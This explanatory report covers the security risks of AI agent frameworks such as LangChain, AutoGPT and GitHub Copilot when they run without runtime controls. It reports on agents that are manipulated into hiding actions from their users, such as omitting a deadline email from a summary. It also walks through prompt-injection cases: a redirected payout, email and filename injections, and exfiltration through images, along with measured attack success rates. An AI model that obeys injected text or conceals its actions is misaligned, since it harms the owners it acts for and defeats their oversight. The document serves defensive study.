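# Security and governance risks of AI agent frameworks deployed without runtime controls

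## What are these agent frameworks, and what is a runtime control?

An AI agent is a program in which a large language model chooses actions and ordinary software carries them out. The model can only produce text on its own. An agent framework is the software that connects the model to tools (functions that read a file, query a database, send an email or charge a card) and runs it in a loop until it finishes a task. LangChain, AutoGPT and GitHub Copilot all run language models this way, though only LangChain is a framework in the strict sense, a kit for programmers. A runtime control is a mechanism that can allow, hold, block or undo an agent's action while the agent is running. All three products can run with such controls or with very few, so "without runtime controls" describes a deployment, meaning one product in one configuration.

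### The agent loop

LangChain defines an agent as "a model calling tools in a loop until a given task is complete". It calls everything around the model the "harness": the prompt, the tools and any code that shapes the model's behavior.

Suppose the owner of an online shop asks an agent to count the complaints that arrived in September and save the number in a file. The developer has given the agent two tools, `query_database` and `write_file`.

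1. The software assembles a text for the model. It contains the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), the owner's request, and a description of each tool with the arguments it takes.
2. The model replies with a tool call, which is a structured request to run a named function with particular arguments. Here the function is `query_database` and the argument is a query that counts the September rows in the complaints table.
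3. The software reads the request, finds the function of that name and runs it, using a database password that the developer stored earlier. The database returns 41.
4. The software adds that result to the conversation and sends the whole of it back to the model.
5. The model proposes a call to `write_file`, with a file name and the text "41 complaints". The software writes the file and reports success to the model.
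6. The model replies with an ordinary sentence and no tool call. The software takes this as the end of the task and shows the sentence to the owner.

The software, not the model, accesses the database in step 3, using the shop's password. In the simplest version of the loop, the software checks only that the model's reply has the right format before running the call. If the password also permits deletion and the tool accepts any query, the software will run a call that empties the complaints table in the same way as the call that counts its rows.

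Step 4 creates a different weakness. The tool's result is added to the same text as the owner's request, with no firm boundary between data and instructions. A customer could write a complaint that contains a command to the agent, and if a later query returns that complaint, the model may follow the command. This is called prompt injection, which means placing text in a model's input to make it follow an attacker's instructions. The agent is then a confused deputy, an older computer security term for a program induced to use its legitimate authority for someone who lacks it. Here, the agent uses its password to the shop's database on behalf of a customer who has none.

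The loop also needs a stopping condition. In LangChain's *Agents*, the loop ends when the model produces a final output or the run reaches an iteration limit. LangChain's standard agent has a default limit of 9,999 steps, and LangChain advises a lower one for production. The default will stop a runaway loop, but only after someone has paid for thousands of steps.

### LangChain, a library

Harrison Chase launched LangChain as an open-source project in October 2022. It is a library, meaning code that developers import into their own programs. Its companion library, LangGraph, is for long-running agents that have to keep their state between steps. LangChain 1.0, released in October 2025, introduced the function `create_agent`, which sets up the loop described above from a model, a list of tools and a system prompt.

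LangChain agents vary in what they can do, because a developer can give an agent any Python function as a tool, and the agent can then reach whatever that function can reach. By 2023 the library already had ready-made connections to the Bash shell, SQL databases, Google Drive and web search. The deployer, the organization that puts an agent to work, decides nearly everything a LangChain agent can reach.

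LangChain supplies runtime controls as middleware, code that runs at chosen points in the agent's loop, such as just before or just after the model runs. Ready-made middleware can retry failed calls, cap the number of model calls, detect personal data, or pause for a human. LangChain recommends pausing before destructive writes and expensive API calls so that a person can approve, edit or reject the action before the run continues. The company says such code is needed because "some policies can't live in a prompt". An agent made from only a model, tools and a prompt has none of this middleware. LangChain also offers a fuller package, Deep Agents, for long coding and research tasks. The company lists a filesystem, summarization, subagents and prompt caching as included by default, but not human approval.

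### AutoGPT, from experiment to platform

Toran Bruce Richards, founder of the video game company Significant Gravitas, released AutoGPT on March 30, 2023, a few weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4. A user typed in a goal, and the program had GPT-4 break it into smaller tasks and work through them using tools such as web search and file storage.

Early versions of AutoGPT, which became famous as an agent that ran itself, asked the user to approve commands by default. The user typed "y" to authorize one command, or "y" with a number to authorize that many in a row. The second option weakened the check, because the user approved commands that the model had not yet proposed. A setting called continuous mode removed the check entirely. The developers recommended against using it and warned that the program might "run forever or carry out actions you would not usually authorize". They also advised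 using a virtual machine for tasks with high security requirements, and told users to read a plugin's code before using it, because a plugin could run any Python code and steal their keys.

That program still exists as AutoGPT Classic, which AutoGPT now calls the project's "former heart". Its command-line documentation still includes AutoGPT's warning about continuous mode.

The current AutoGPT platform is a different product. AutoGPT describes it as a place to create, deploy and manage "continuous agents", which run in the cloud indefinitely and start work when triggered. Users can also host the platform themselves. AutoGPT's *Agent Builder Guide* explains that users build workflows in a visual editor by connecting blocks on a canvas, each of which performs a single action, such as generating text or calling an API. This can leave the model much less freedom than it had in 2023, because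 a person has set the sequence in advance. Findings about either AutoGPT Classic or the platform therefore need to be rechecked before they are applied to the other.

AutoGPT's *AutoPilot*, a chat assistant that builds and runs agents from a typed description, brings back some of the earlier freedom. It can also run supported blocks directly, make HTTP requests to services the user has configured, and write and execute code. The company now presents the product as a team of "AI experts" for research, sales and operations, whose work the user reviews and can turn into recurring routines.

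Agents can connect to a wide range of systems. In AutoGPT's published list of integrations, 11 blocks cover Gmail, including sending mail, and 58 cover GitHub. One block runs SQL queries on the user's own database, and two others can call any API over HTTP. Other blocks handle PayPal payments and invoices, Stripe accounts, and a Stripe wallet meant for purchases by agents, which has nine blocks of its own. Some connections give the agent less authority than others. The one for Aave, a cryptocurrency lending service, prepares transactions but does not sign them, so the agent cannot complete them through that connection alone.

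### GitHub Copilot, a finished product

GitHub Copilot began as code completion, which suggested the next lines while a programmer typed. The programmer decided whether to keep each suggestion, and Copilot executed nothing. GitHub's *Application card* covers products that do much more, including an agent that works on GitHub's side, one that works in a programmer's terminal, a kit for building other agents on top of Copilot, a desktop app, and a service called Spark that writes and hosts whole web applications.

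The Copilot cloud agent takes a task, such as a bug report, and works on it in the background. GitHub's *Overview of Copilot cloud agent* lists fixing bugs, adding small features, improving tests and updating documentation among its jobs. The agent writes its changes on a branch, a separate line of work inside a repository (a project's store of code), then opens a pull request, a proposal to merge the changes into the main code. GitHub (2025) offered it on all paid plans as the "coding agent". By April 2026 the company was calling it the "cloud agent", and older reports about the coding agent concern the same product line.

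GitHub runs this agent in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits which files, networks and systems a program can reach. GitHub destroys the sandbox when the session ends. The agent can access only the repository it is working on and can push to only one branch. The only stored passwords or keys it gets are those someone has added specifically for Copilot. These limits follow the principle of least privilege, which gives a program only the access its current task needs.

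The agent also scans the code it writes. GitHub checks each newly added dependency, meaning outside code that the project relies on, against a database for malware and for known vulnerabilities rated High or Critical under CVSS, which scores severity from 0 to 10. A CVE number is a vulnerability's public identifier.

Copilot CLI, the terminal version, runs on the programmer's own machine, where it can create, change and delete files and execute commands. By default it can access only the folder where the user started it, and it asks permission before modifying files or running commands that may be dangerous. GitHub states in the overview of its card for the tool that all actions require explicit permission prompts. This is true by default, but the same card documents options such as `--allow-all-tools` and `--allow-all`, which waive the prompts, and GitHub adds that people who use "autopilot"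 mode will typically grant full permissions.

The cloud agent can also run as an automation, on a schedule or in response to an event, without a person starting each task. GitHub notes that text from untrusted users could then become part of the prompt, so it has the user choose exactly which tools an automation may use and, by default, ignores events from people without write access to the repository.

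### The Model Context Protocol

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard way to connect agents to tools without writing custom code for each pairing. A program called an MCP server offers a set of tools, and any agent that supports the protocol can call them. One of AutoGPT's blocks connects to any MCP server, and AutoGPT also runs its own server, through which other AI tools can use the platform.

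The drawback of this convenience is that one connection can add many powers at once. AutoGPT lists access to actions in more than 8,000 apps through the MCP server of the automation company Zapier. The server may also belong to someone else. GitHub warns developers who use its kit that a malicious or misconfigured server could introduce harmful behavior or expose sensitive data, and leaves them to judge which servers to trust.

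### Controls before a run and controls during it

A deployer can restrict an agent before it starts. The most familiar method is testing. GitHub runs new models through sets of coding tasks, and a review board decides whether each model reaches users. Tests cover only a sample of behavior, though, and a working agent will meet inputs that nobody tested. GitHub also advises companies to plan their policies before they switch on Copilot in the cloud.

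The system prompt is another control of this kind, and a weak one. A developer can write "never delete customer records" into it and the model will usually comply, but nothing in the software forces it to.

A tool list, or capability gate, is firmer. It fixes which tools an agent may use but does not check how the agent uses them. The shop's agent cannot send email because no email tool is on its list. But `query_database` is on the list, which allows queries that delete complaints as well as queries that count them.

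Closing that gap requires a control that acts during the run. Per-call authorization is a decision made outside the model about whether a particular tool call, with its particular argument values, may go ahead. For the shop, a rule might allow queries that only read data and refuse all others. This rule is crude, but nothing the model reads can change it. Developers who build on Copilot's kit can put the rule in a hook, which is their own code that runs before each tool call. Developers who use LangChain can write it as middleware. In both cases the deployer has to supply the rule, because the software has no built-in information about which of the shop's tables are valuable.

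Human approval pauses an agent's proposed action until a person accepts it. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review*, written for a competing agent kit, sensibly recommends automatic checks for inspecting a tool's arguments and results, and human approval for side effects such as cancellations, edits and shell commands. The Copilot cloud agent has two built-in pauses. A human must review and merge its draft pull requests, and the person who requested the work cannot approve them. Automated workflows, which run a project's code on GitHub's machines, also wait until someone with write access clicks a button, but customers can turn this second pause off.

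Branches also make an agent's work easy to undo. A reviewer who dislikes the work can close the pull request, and the main code stays unchanged. Actions in most of the other systems on these lists are harder to undo. For example, nobody can recall an email that the recipient has read, and a payment may be hard to get back.

### Monitoring and enforcement

Runtime monitoring means recording and examining an agent's actions as they happen. It can detect a harmful action but can't stop it unless someone connects the monitoring to a control. If the shop's agent deleted the complaints table, a good log would record the exact query and the minute it ran, but would not prevent the deletion.

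Logs are still useful. An audit log records who or what took each action, when, and on whose authority. Without one, the shop's owner might not learn for weeks why the table was empty. The cloud agent's commits (saved sets of changes) are signed, name the person who started the task as co-author, and link to a log of the session. LangChain sells a tracing service, LangSmith, that records each step of the loop and can flag problems and propose fixes. These are all forms of monitoring, and a company with nothing else has not limited what its agent can do.

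The cloud agent's firewall does both enforcement and monitoring. It enforces a limit by blocking connections to internet hosts outside an approved list, and it is on by default. It also monitors the agent by adding a warning to the pull request when it blocks something, with the address and the command that tried to reach it. GitHub's documentation says that the firewall covers only processes the agent starts through its command-line tool, which excludes MCP servers, and that a sophisticated attack may get around it. Customers can also switch it off. Since April 2026, an organization can fix the setting for all its repositories at once (GitHub, *Organization firewall settings for Copilot cloud agent*, 2026), but the default still leaves the choice to each repository.

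The table sets out the kinds of control by what they can and cannot stop.

| Kind | When it works | What it can stop | What it cannot stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing | Before deployment | The release of an agent that fails a known test | Failures on inputs that no test contained |
| System prompt | Written before; the model reads it during the run | Nothing by force, though it makes some calls less likely | A harmful call that the model makes anyway |
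| Tool list (capability gate) | Fixed before; applies throughout the run | Any use of a tool that is not on the list | Harmful use of a tool that is on it |
| Least-privilege access | Granted before; the database or service applies it during the run | Access beyond what the task needs | Misuse of the access that the task does need |
| Sandbox and firewall | During the run | Contact with files, networks and systems outside the boundary | Damage inside the boundary, or through a channel it does not cover |
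| Per-call authorization | During the run, before each action | A call whose arguments break a rule | A call that obeys every rule and is still a mistake |
| Human approval | During the run, before chosen actions | An action that the reviewer recognizes as wrong | An action that the reviewer accepts without noticing the harm, or one that never triggers a pause |
| Step limit | During the run | An endless loop | Harm that takes only a few steps |
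| Monitoring and audit logs | During the run and afterwards | Nothing, unless an alert triggers one of the controls above | The action on record, which has already happened |

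## What do the frameworks check before an action runs?

Before running a tool call, LangChain by default checks that the developer has supplied a tool of that name and that the arguments have the right form. It doesn't check whether the business behind the agent would accept the values, so developers have to add that check themselves. Two audits from 2026 found the same gap in other agent software. AutoGPT Classic and the interactive versions of GitHub Copilot prompt a person for approval before running many actions, but the user can turn the prompts off.

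### A tool call's path through LangChain

When the model's reply contains a tool call, LangChain passes the call to a component called ToolNode. According to LangChain's *ToolNode* reference page, `create_agent` uses this component internally, so an agent built the standard way sends its tool calls through it.

ToolNode keeps the developer's tools in a table indexed by name. Suppose a shop's support agent proposes `issue_refund` with a payment number and an amount of 40. ToolNode finds the function in the table, then compares the arguments with the tool's schema, which lists each argument the function takes and its type. Developers can write the schema themselves, but if they supply a plain Python function, LangChain infers one from the code. If the arguments fit the schema, the function runs and the shop refunds $40.

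If the model had written "forty" where the schema requires a number, the function would not run. ToolNode would send the model a description of the error, and the model could correct the call and try again. This is a sensible way to handle a model's mistakes, but it does little against an attacker, whose values will normally have the right type.

A refund call for 40,000 passes the form check because the amount has the same type as 40. A call with another customer's payment number also passes because the number has the same format as this customer's. A developer can tighten the schema, for instance by setting a maximum amount of 100, and the form check then partly serves as authorization. But that maximum is the same in every conversation, and the schema doesn't include who is logged in, so it can't require that the payment belong to the person asking for the refund.

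LangChain lets developers add a stronger check by passing ToolNode a function called `wrap_tool_call`, which receives each request before the tool runs and can refuse it. ToolNode has no such function by default.

LangChain also lets a developer fill in sensitive arguments from the agent's stored state instead of having the model supply them, and it leaves those arguments out of the description that the model receives. If the customer's identity comes from the login in this way, an injected instruction has no identity argument to overwrite. The developer still has to write the code in the refund function that compares that identity with the owner of the payment.

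### An audit of three frameworks

In June 2026 Mellafe Zuvic, an independent security researcher in Chile, looked for the same gap in other software. In *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026), he examined LangChain together with LangGraph, LlamaIndex (another open-source kit for building agents) and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which lets agents use the services of the payment company Stripe. He looked at whether each one checks the actual argument values in a model's tool call against a policy before the call runs.

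He counted only checks that were deterministic and fail-closed. A deterministic check applies fixed rules and uses no language model. A fail-closed check blocks the call when no rule covers it or when the check itself breaks down.

These findings come from public source code, read at fixed commits so that anyone can look up the same lines. The commits were 00ad96c for LangChain, bdb323e for LangGraph, 520aa4e (version 0.14.23) for LlamaIndex, 0b4961f for the classic version of the Stripe toolkit, and f54c9e6 for its main version. By default, all three projects gate capabilities, but none authorizes argument values.

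Mellafe Zuvic found the gap in both LangChain's current path and its older one. In older agents, a parser turns the model's text into a tool name and an input, then a dispatcher looks up the name and calls the tool. LangChain also has callbacks, functions that developers use to observe each step of a run, but developers can't rely on a callback's return value to block an action. LlamaIndex works in much the same way. When a model calls a tool that does not exist, LlamaIndex returns "not found" to the model and raises no security alert. It pauses for a human only where a tool's author has programmed a pause.

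The Stripe toolkit matters most because its tools move money. It has two coarse limits, a list of permitted actions and Stripe's restricted keys, which confine a program to certain kinds of operation. Within those limits, the toolkit passes on whatever amount, currency, customer or redirect address the model supplies. Stripe also runs a remote MCP server that may check more, but Mellafe Zuvic did not examine its internals.

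The paper reports no CVE, which is fair, since these products work as designed. The finding is narrower than the paper's title may suggest. It applies to developers who give an agent tools with real effects and use the model's arguments without checking them. A LangChain developer whose refund function checks who owns the payment does not have this problem.

### The redirected payout

Mellafe Zuvic also ran the default path. His test program defines two LangChain tools, `update_payout_account` and `issue_refund`, and connects them to a mock of a merchant's payment system. The payment company sends the merchant's takings to a payout account, and the merchant's real one is `acct_MERCHANT_001`.

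The test assumes that a prompt injection has already succeeded. It replaces the model's reply with fixed text that contains a call to `update_payout_account` with the account `acct_ATTACKER_999`. LangChain's dispatcher finds a tool with that name, which the developer provided for legitimate account changes, and the argument has the right form, so the function runs. The mock system then records the attacker's account as the payout destination.

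The call went through because the software had no step for checking which accounts the merchant had verified, not because anything malfunctioned. The same call failed when Mellafe Zuvic sent it through ScopeGate, a control he wrote that does check a list of verified accounts.

A scripted reply can't show that a real model would propose this call. Mellafe Zuvic tested that separately, using a replica of a WhatsApp payment assistant and malicious text that posed as a routine finance update. Two inexpensive models, GLM-4.5-Air and GPT-4o mini, attempted the unauthorized payout in all ten trials. In a wider comparison of 27 models, attempt rates varied widely, averaging 60.3% for 12 cheaper models and 18.9% for 15 flagship models. A preview of Gemini 3.1 Pro made no unauthorized attempts. These figures come from one author's collection of attacks in a test environment, and they count attempts,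 so they don't estimate how often working agents lose money.

### A comparison of four systems that delegate

An agent may also hand parts of its task to other agents, called sub-agents, which then need some authority of their own. *Delegation Without Trust* (Dantuluri and Sundi, August 2026) studies this arrangement and requires that an agent be unable to exceed its delegated authority, even if an attacker controls every word the model writes.

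They consider four threats:

- **Confused deputy:** injected text turns an agent's own authority to the attacker's purpose.
- **Token theft:** an attacker copies a credential and uses it from somewhere else.
- **Privilege escalation:** injected text leads an agent to obtain or use permissions that its task does not need.
- **Compromised sub-agent:** an attacker takes over a sub-agent that holds far more authority than its small part of the task requires.

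They derive eight requirements from these threats and apply them to LangGraph, CrewAI, AutoGen and MCP's authorization specification. CrewAI and Microsoft's AutoGen are kits for building teams of agents. AutoGen is unrelated to AutoGPT.

LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen met none of the eight requirements by default and were vulnerable to all four threats. MCP did somewhat better, as the table shows.

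| Requirement | LangGraph, CrewAI, AutoGen | MCP specification |
|---|---|---|
| Every handover of authority traces back to a person's grant | Absent | Partial |
| Each handover can only narrow the authority | Absent | Absent |
| A credential works only for the program that received it | Absent | Partial |
| Credentials expire quickly | Absent | Provided |
| Keys and secrets change automatically | Absent | Partial |
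| Withdrawn authority stops working promptly | Absent | Partial |
| A tamper-evident log ties each privileged action to its chain of authority | Absent | Absent |
| Software outside the model makes the authorization decision | Absent | Partial |

MCP partially protects against token theft by tying each token to one server, so a thief cannot use a stolen token at another. The MCP column needs some caution, though, because a separate table on identity standards in the same paper rates MCP's support for changing keys and withdrawing authority as absent and its logging as partial, the reverse of the ratings above. According to the accompanying text, MCP also does not trace authority from one agent to another. Dantuluri and Sundi invite readers to scrutinize individual ratings of the standards.

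The evidence is also uneven across the columns. Dantuluri and Sundi ran only LangGraph (version 1.2.10), using a script in place of the model, and saw that tool calls outside the agent's task went through. For CrewAI 1.15.13 and AutoGen 0.7.5, they inspected the code that runs tools. For MCP, they read the specification dated July 28, 2026, so they could learn what the standard requires but not how any particular server behaves.

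They also built a "default runtime", in which all the agents share one broad credential and the model decides what it may do. It failed against all four threats. This result adds little, because they built the runtime without any of the eight protections.

Both authors work for VotalAI, which sells a control product called LLM Shield, and their paper explains how that product meets all eight requirements. This conflict of interest gives readers reason to be wary of the checklist. The authors also have not released their test code, whereas Mellafe Zuvic published his. But Mellafe Zuvic independently reached the same conclusion about LangGraph from the source code, and LangChain's documentation shows that the `wrap_tool_call` slot is empty by default.

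Neither paper examined AutoGPT or GitHub Copilot. Their findings can't simply be carried over to those two products, which have different defaults.

### Optional protections in LangChain

LangChain's main built-in protection against harmful calls is human approval, which is off by default. According to LangChain's *Human-in-the-loop*, the developer turns it on by adding the approval middleware, listing the tools that need approval, and providing storage so the run can wait for an answer. Any tool not on the list runs without a pause. If a developer lists `issue_refund` and adds `update_payout_account` to the agent a month later, the new tool will run unreviewed until someone adds it to the list.

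Since LangChain 1.3.3, the developer can also attach a condition that depends on a call's arguments. For example, refunds under $50 could run immediately, while larger ones wait for a person to review them. This comes close to per-call authorization, with a reviewer deciding on the calls that the rule doesn't allow to run automatically.

LangChain checks the condition again when the agent resumes, so an action can run even after a reviewer rejects it. Suppose the shop keeps its $50 limit in a setting that managers can change, and someone raises it to $500 while a $200 refund is waiting. If the reviewer then rejects the refund, LangChain ignores the rejection and issues it anyway, because a $200 refund no longer requires a pause. LangChain documents this behavior and tells developers to write conditions that give the same result both times.

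A second problem can arise in the newer mode, which pauses separately for each call. If a program sends several answers together and one is invalid, the other tools can run while their requests still appear to be waiting. Answering those requests again runs the tools twice, so a refund would be paid twice. LangChain advises developers to check the answers before sending them together, or to send them one at a time.

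LangChain's *Guardrails* recommends human approval for financial transfers, changes to production data and messages to outsiders. It also shows developers how to write their own checks, using either fixed rules or a second model. Fixed rules are fast and predictable but may miss subtle violations. A second model can catch some of these but costs more. A fixed rule is better for simple checks, such as whether an account number is on a list.

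LangChain's Deep Agents package has another optional control, which lets developers write rules that allow or deny file access by path, such as permitting writes only inside `/workspace/`. LangChain applies the first matching rule and allows any operation that matches none, so a developer who wants to deny access by default has to end the list with a rule that denies everything. The rules cover only the package's own file tools, so custom tools, MCP tools and shell commands in a sandbox can still reach forbidden files.

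### AutoGPT's settings

AutoGPT Classic has the opposite default and asks for approval before each command unless the user turns this off. The prompt protects users only if they read the commands instead of typing "y" out of habit.

On the AutoGPT platform, the user's workflow fixes the order of the blocks but not the values that pass between them. If the user connects a block that generates text to a block that makes payments, the model may choose the values used in the payment.

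### Copilot's approvals, network limits and logs

Copilot's defaults depend on where it runs. The terminal version asks before risky actions unless the programmer turns off the prompts. Copilot also runs in VS Code, Microsoft's code editor, which has its own approval settings. VS Code's *Manage approvals and permissions* describes a setting, `chat.tools.global.autoApprove`, that approves all tools in every project, and a separate bypass that lasts for a single session. The security company Cantina thinks such settings are usually the first shortcut teams take once coding agents prove useful. Cantina's *How auto-approve changes the control boundary for coding agents* also describes an Autopilot mode, which approves every tool and keeps the agent working until it finishes the task.

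VS Code's *Use tools with agents* explains that sandboxing is a separate setting from approval, and that a command the user approves stays within the sandbox. A careless approval therefore does less damage if a sandbox is configured. VS Code's documentation also advises users to review the actual commands, paths, addresses and accounts, not only the agent's explanation of them. In the payout example, the agent's summary might read "updated bank details as requested", and only the account number would reveal the fraud.

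No one approves each command the cloud agent runs, so it relies more on the sandbox, the firewall and later review of its code. The firewall's recommended allowlist covers hosts from which the agent can download a project's dependencies. GitHub's *Configure internet access for Copilot coding agent* (2025) introduced repository settings for adding hosts, dropping the recommended list for a stricter setup, or disabling the firewall entirely. The agent can always reach the hosts it uses to interact with GitHub, according to GitHub's *Customize the firewall*.

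As with MCP servers, the firewall does not apply to setup steps, the commands a team configures to prepare the agent's environment, according to GitHub's *Customize the agent firewall*. GitHub warns there that customers should not consider the firewall "a comprehensive security solution".

Fixing the firewall setting for a whole organization takes a deliberate choice by an administrator, whereas the session logs are on without one.

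| Product and configuration | Protection | On by default? | Main way around it |
|---|---|---|---|
| LangChain, standard agent | Tool list and check of argument form | Yes | A harmful value of the right type passes |
| LangChain, standard agent | Human approval | No | Tools missing from the developer's list never pause |
| LangChain, standard agent | Per-call authorization | No | The developer has to write it |
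| LangChain Deep Agents | File path rules | No | Custom tools, MCP tools and shell commands |
| AutoGPT Classic | Approval of each command | Yes | Continuous mode, or approval in batches |
| AutoGPT platform | Sequence of blocks in a workflow | Yes, as the user builds it | AutoPilot can run supported blocks directly |
| Copilot CLI | Approval prompts | Yes | `--allow-all` and similar options |
| Copilot in VS Code | Approval prompts | Yes | Global auto-approval or a session bypass |
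| Copilot cloud agent | Firewall | Yes | Repository settings, MCP servers, setup steps |
| Copilot cloud agent | One firewall policy for the organization | No | Each repository keeps its own setting |
| Copilot cloud agent | Session logs | Yes | They only record |

### Why framework makers leave authorization to developers

In its reference pages for Deep Agents, LangChain openly describes the package as following a "trust the LLM" model, in which an agent can do anything its tools allow. It gives developers the sound advice to set limits in the tools or the sandbox rather than rely on the model to restrict its own actions.

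LangChain's *Security policy* tells developers to assume that a model may use a credential in any way its permissions allow. It recommends issuing a read-only database password, or one that covers only the tables the agent needs. In 2024, LangChain likewise distinguished security vulnerabilities from "developer responsibility" in its bug bounty program and listed tools among the targets the program didn't cover.

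Microsoft similarly describes security in its Agent Framework as a shared responsibility, in which the framework supplies building blocks and developers validate inputs, secure the flow of data and configure the tools. This division of engineering work does not settle who is legally liable when something goes wrong.

The framework makers are right that they cannot write the rules, because a general-purpose library has no list of the bank accounts that belong to the businesses using it. ScopeGate needs such a list too, and its operator has to enter the verified accounts. Mellafe Zuvic insists that this list must never come from a model, even indirectly, because an injection that can change the proposed account could then also change the list.

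Their case is weaker on what should happen when no rule exists, where LangChain runs the call. It could instead refuse any tool the developer has marked as able to change something until the developer writes a rule or expressly waives one. This default would annoy people building prototypes, and many would probably waive the rule and forget about it, so it's hard to know how much harm it would prevent. It would at least make the omission visible in the code.

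Restricting credentials works well for the shop's complaints table, since an agent that only counts complaints never needs to delete them. It works less well for payouts, because an agent that has to update the merchant's account needs a key that allows it, and that key will work for any account number unless the payment service checks the destination. If the service doesn't, the developer has to compare the number with a verified list, either inside the tool or in a check that runs before it.

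## How can an attacker turn an agent against its owner?

An attacker can plant text that changes what the model proposes, or exploit a bug in the software around the model. Developers can fix a bug permanently, but planted text works even on a fully updated agent because the agent is designed to act on what it reads. Researchers have disclosed both kinds of problem across LangChain, AutoGPT and GitHub Copilot. These disclosures are not evidence that criminals have exploited the flaws.

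### Why a model obeys text it should only read

A language model receives the system prompt, the owner's request and the email that the agent has just opened as one sequence of tokens, the fragments of words that it processes. A well-written database program, by contrast, sends a query and the customer's name separately, so the database doesn't run any commands contained in the name. Markers in the model's sequence show where the email begins, and developers train models to distrust instructions that follow such a marker. This training makes a model less likely to obey the email but can't guarantee that it won't, because the model has learned a tendency from examples and an attacker can keep trying wordings that the examples didn't cover.

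An agent can't simply ignore every instruction in outside text, because its job may be to follow some of them. The Copilot cloud agent, for example, is meant to carry out the requests in a bug report, which a stranger may have written. The same report can include "make the login page load faster" and "add this address to the list of administrators", both in the same tone. To tell which request to follow, the agent needs to know what the project's owner wants, and the report doesn't contain that information.

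An attacker only has to get text in front of the model. Mellafe Zuvic assumes an attacker who controls no code, only content such as web pages, support tickets, product descriptions, earlier tool results and messages from other agents. Even a file name can be enough. According to Tenable's *Github Copilot Chat Prompt Injection via Filename*, version 0.28.0 of Copilot Chat sometimes followed instructions in a file's name when running in agent mode in VS Code.

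An owner may not notice that an attacker has manipulated their agent. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an assistant to check for urgent email. A fake marketing message in the inbox contains instructions to mark an email about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. The agent does both, and the user receives a normal-looking summary that omits the deadline. The agent's tool history would show the change, but Dziemian and colleagues think such histories are too long and complex for people to check effectively.

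### Private data, untrusted text and a way out

To steal data through an agent, an attacker needs the agent to have access to private data, read untrusted text, and have a way to send information out. The way out can be hard to spot. In 2024, Willison described one in *GitHub Copilot Chat* that needed no email tool or file upload. Copilot Chat could display images in its replies. To display an image, a program requests it from a web address, and that address can contain private text, which then reaches whoever runs the server. GitHub fixed this by stopping Copilot Chat from loading images from untrusted domains. Willison had already seen the same weakness in ChatGPT, Google Bard and Amazon Q, among others.

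Removing any one of these conditions prevents the theft. An agent that reads strangers' messages but has no private data has nothing to leak, and an agent that reads only its owner's text never receives the attacker's instructions. If the agent has no outbound channel, an injection may still fool it, but the data can't leave. Many useful agents need all three, however. An email assistant, for example, reads private mail, receives mail from anyone and sends replies.

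An attacker can do damage without the outbound channel. In Mellafe Zuvic's test, redirecting the payout required only an injected instruction and a tool that could change the account number. A firewall would not have helped, since the agent was allowed to contact the payment system.

### Measured attempt rates

Mellafe Zuvic compared how 27 models respond to injections. He counted an attempt whenever a model proposed a forbidden tool call or reproduced a marker he had planted in place of a secret. He ran the tests in a sandbox that blocked outgoing traffic, so no real money or data could move.

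Both averages, 60.3% for the cheaper models and 18.9% for the flagships, include some unusually high scores. GLM-5.2, one of the flagships, had a rate of only 8.7%. Mellafe Zuvic gives no confidence interval for either average. He also sorted the models by cost and suitability for heavy traffic, without data on which ones companies run.

The wording of an injection made a large difference. In a separate set of tests, Mellafe Zuvic compared a crude demand with a message that presented the same action as a necessary part of the user's task. The rate at which Mistral Large attempted the action rose from 2.7% to 45.9%, Gemma 3 12B's rate rose from zero to 57.1%, and GLM-4.7's rose from 28.3% to 100%. A company that tests its agent only with crude injections could therefore greatly underestimate the risk. Latam-GPT, a model for Latin America, was an exception in Spanish, where its rate fell from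 24% to 4%, but he warns that the model may just have had trouble formatting its tool calls.

Dziemian and colleagues independently measured much lower rates. Gray Swan AI, a company that tests AI systems for security weaknesses, ran a public competition with $40,000 in prizes. The UK AI Security Institute and several model developers sponsored it. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios. Of these scenarios, 18 involved tool use, 15 involved coding and 8 involved controlling a computer through its screen. Participants succeeded 8,648 times, about 3.2% of attempts. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

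These figures don't contradict Mellafe Zuvic's, because the two studies counted different things. He used a prepared set of attacks, whereas the competition's total includes every draft participants tried, however poor. The studies also tested different models, and most of the competition's scenarios required the agent to both carry out the harmful action and hide it from the user in its final answer.

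Dziemian and colleagues call their results an upper bound on how vulnerable agents are to attacks within a single turn. Real attackers often know less than the participants, who could read the whole conversation before writing an injection and knew the exact action they had to cause. But in most scenarios, an attack that caused the harm didn't count as a success if the agent's answer revealed it. This concealment rule lowered the success rates, so the percentages may not be an upper bound on how often attacks cause harm.

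Attackers can also make up for a low success rate by trying many times, since sending 500 emails costs almost nothing. For every model, successes increased roughly in line with attempts throughout the competition, so participants didn't run out of attacks that worked. If each attempt had an independent 0.5% chance of success, an attacker would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 200 attempts and a 92% chance in 500. These figures are only a rough guide, because real attempts aren't independent and some scenarios were harder than others.

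Switching to another company's model gives limited protection. Some attack templates worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and against several model families. In the competition, a model's capability was only weakly related to its resistance to injection.

The 13 models date from 2025, and injection resistance may have changed since. Gray Swan held further rounds between early 2026 and August, according to Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026) tested a newer model, Claude Sonnet 5, on a narrower task in which injected documents corrupted the compliance paperwork a model produced. It reports a mean success rate of 10.7% against Claude Sonnet 5, 55.8% against the older GPT-4o, and between 83.8% and 89.7% against three small open models. Claude Sonnet 5 almost always resisted attempts to override its task or extract data, but other kinds of injection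 worked more often and raised the average.

A model's price is a poor guide to how well it resists injected instructions. *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* (2026) compares two inexpensive models, GPT-4o mini and Claude Haiku. In one trial, GPT-4o mini looked up a calendar, read an injected instruction there and immediately sent an email to the attacker's address. In another trial, Claude Haiku read an injected instruction to change someone's permissions but finished its audit without doing so. However, in all four trials of one data-deletion test, Claude Haiku called no tools and so never read the injected instruction, which means that a model's good score on such a test can partly reflect work it didn't do.

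### GitHub Copilot's disclosed flaws

Despite GitHub's 2024 fix for images, Omer Mayraz of the security company Legit Security found another way to get data out of Copilot Chat through images in June 2025, this time in the assistant built into GitHub itself. According to Legit Security's *CamoLeak*, he could silently extract source code and secrets from private repositories and control Copilot's answers, for instance to make it recommend malicious code. The flaw had a CVSS score of 9.6.

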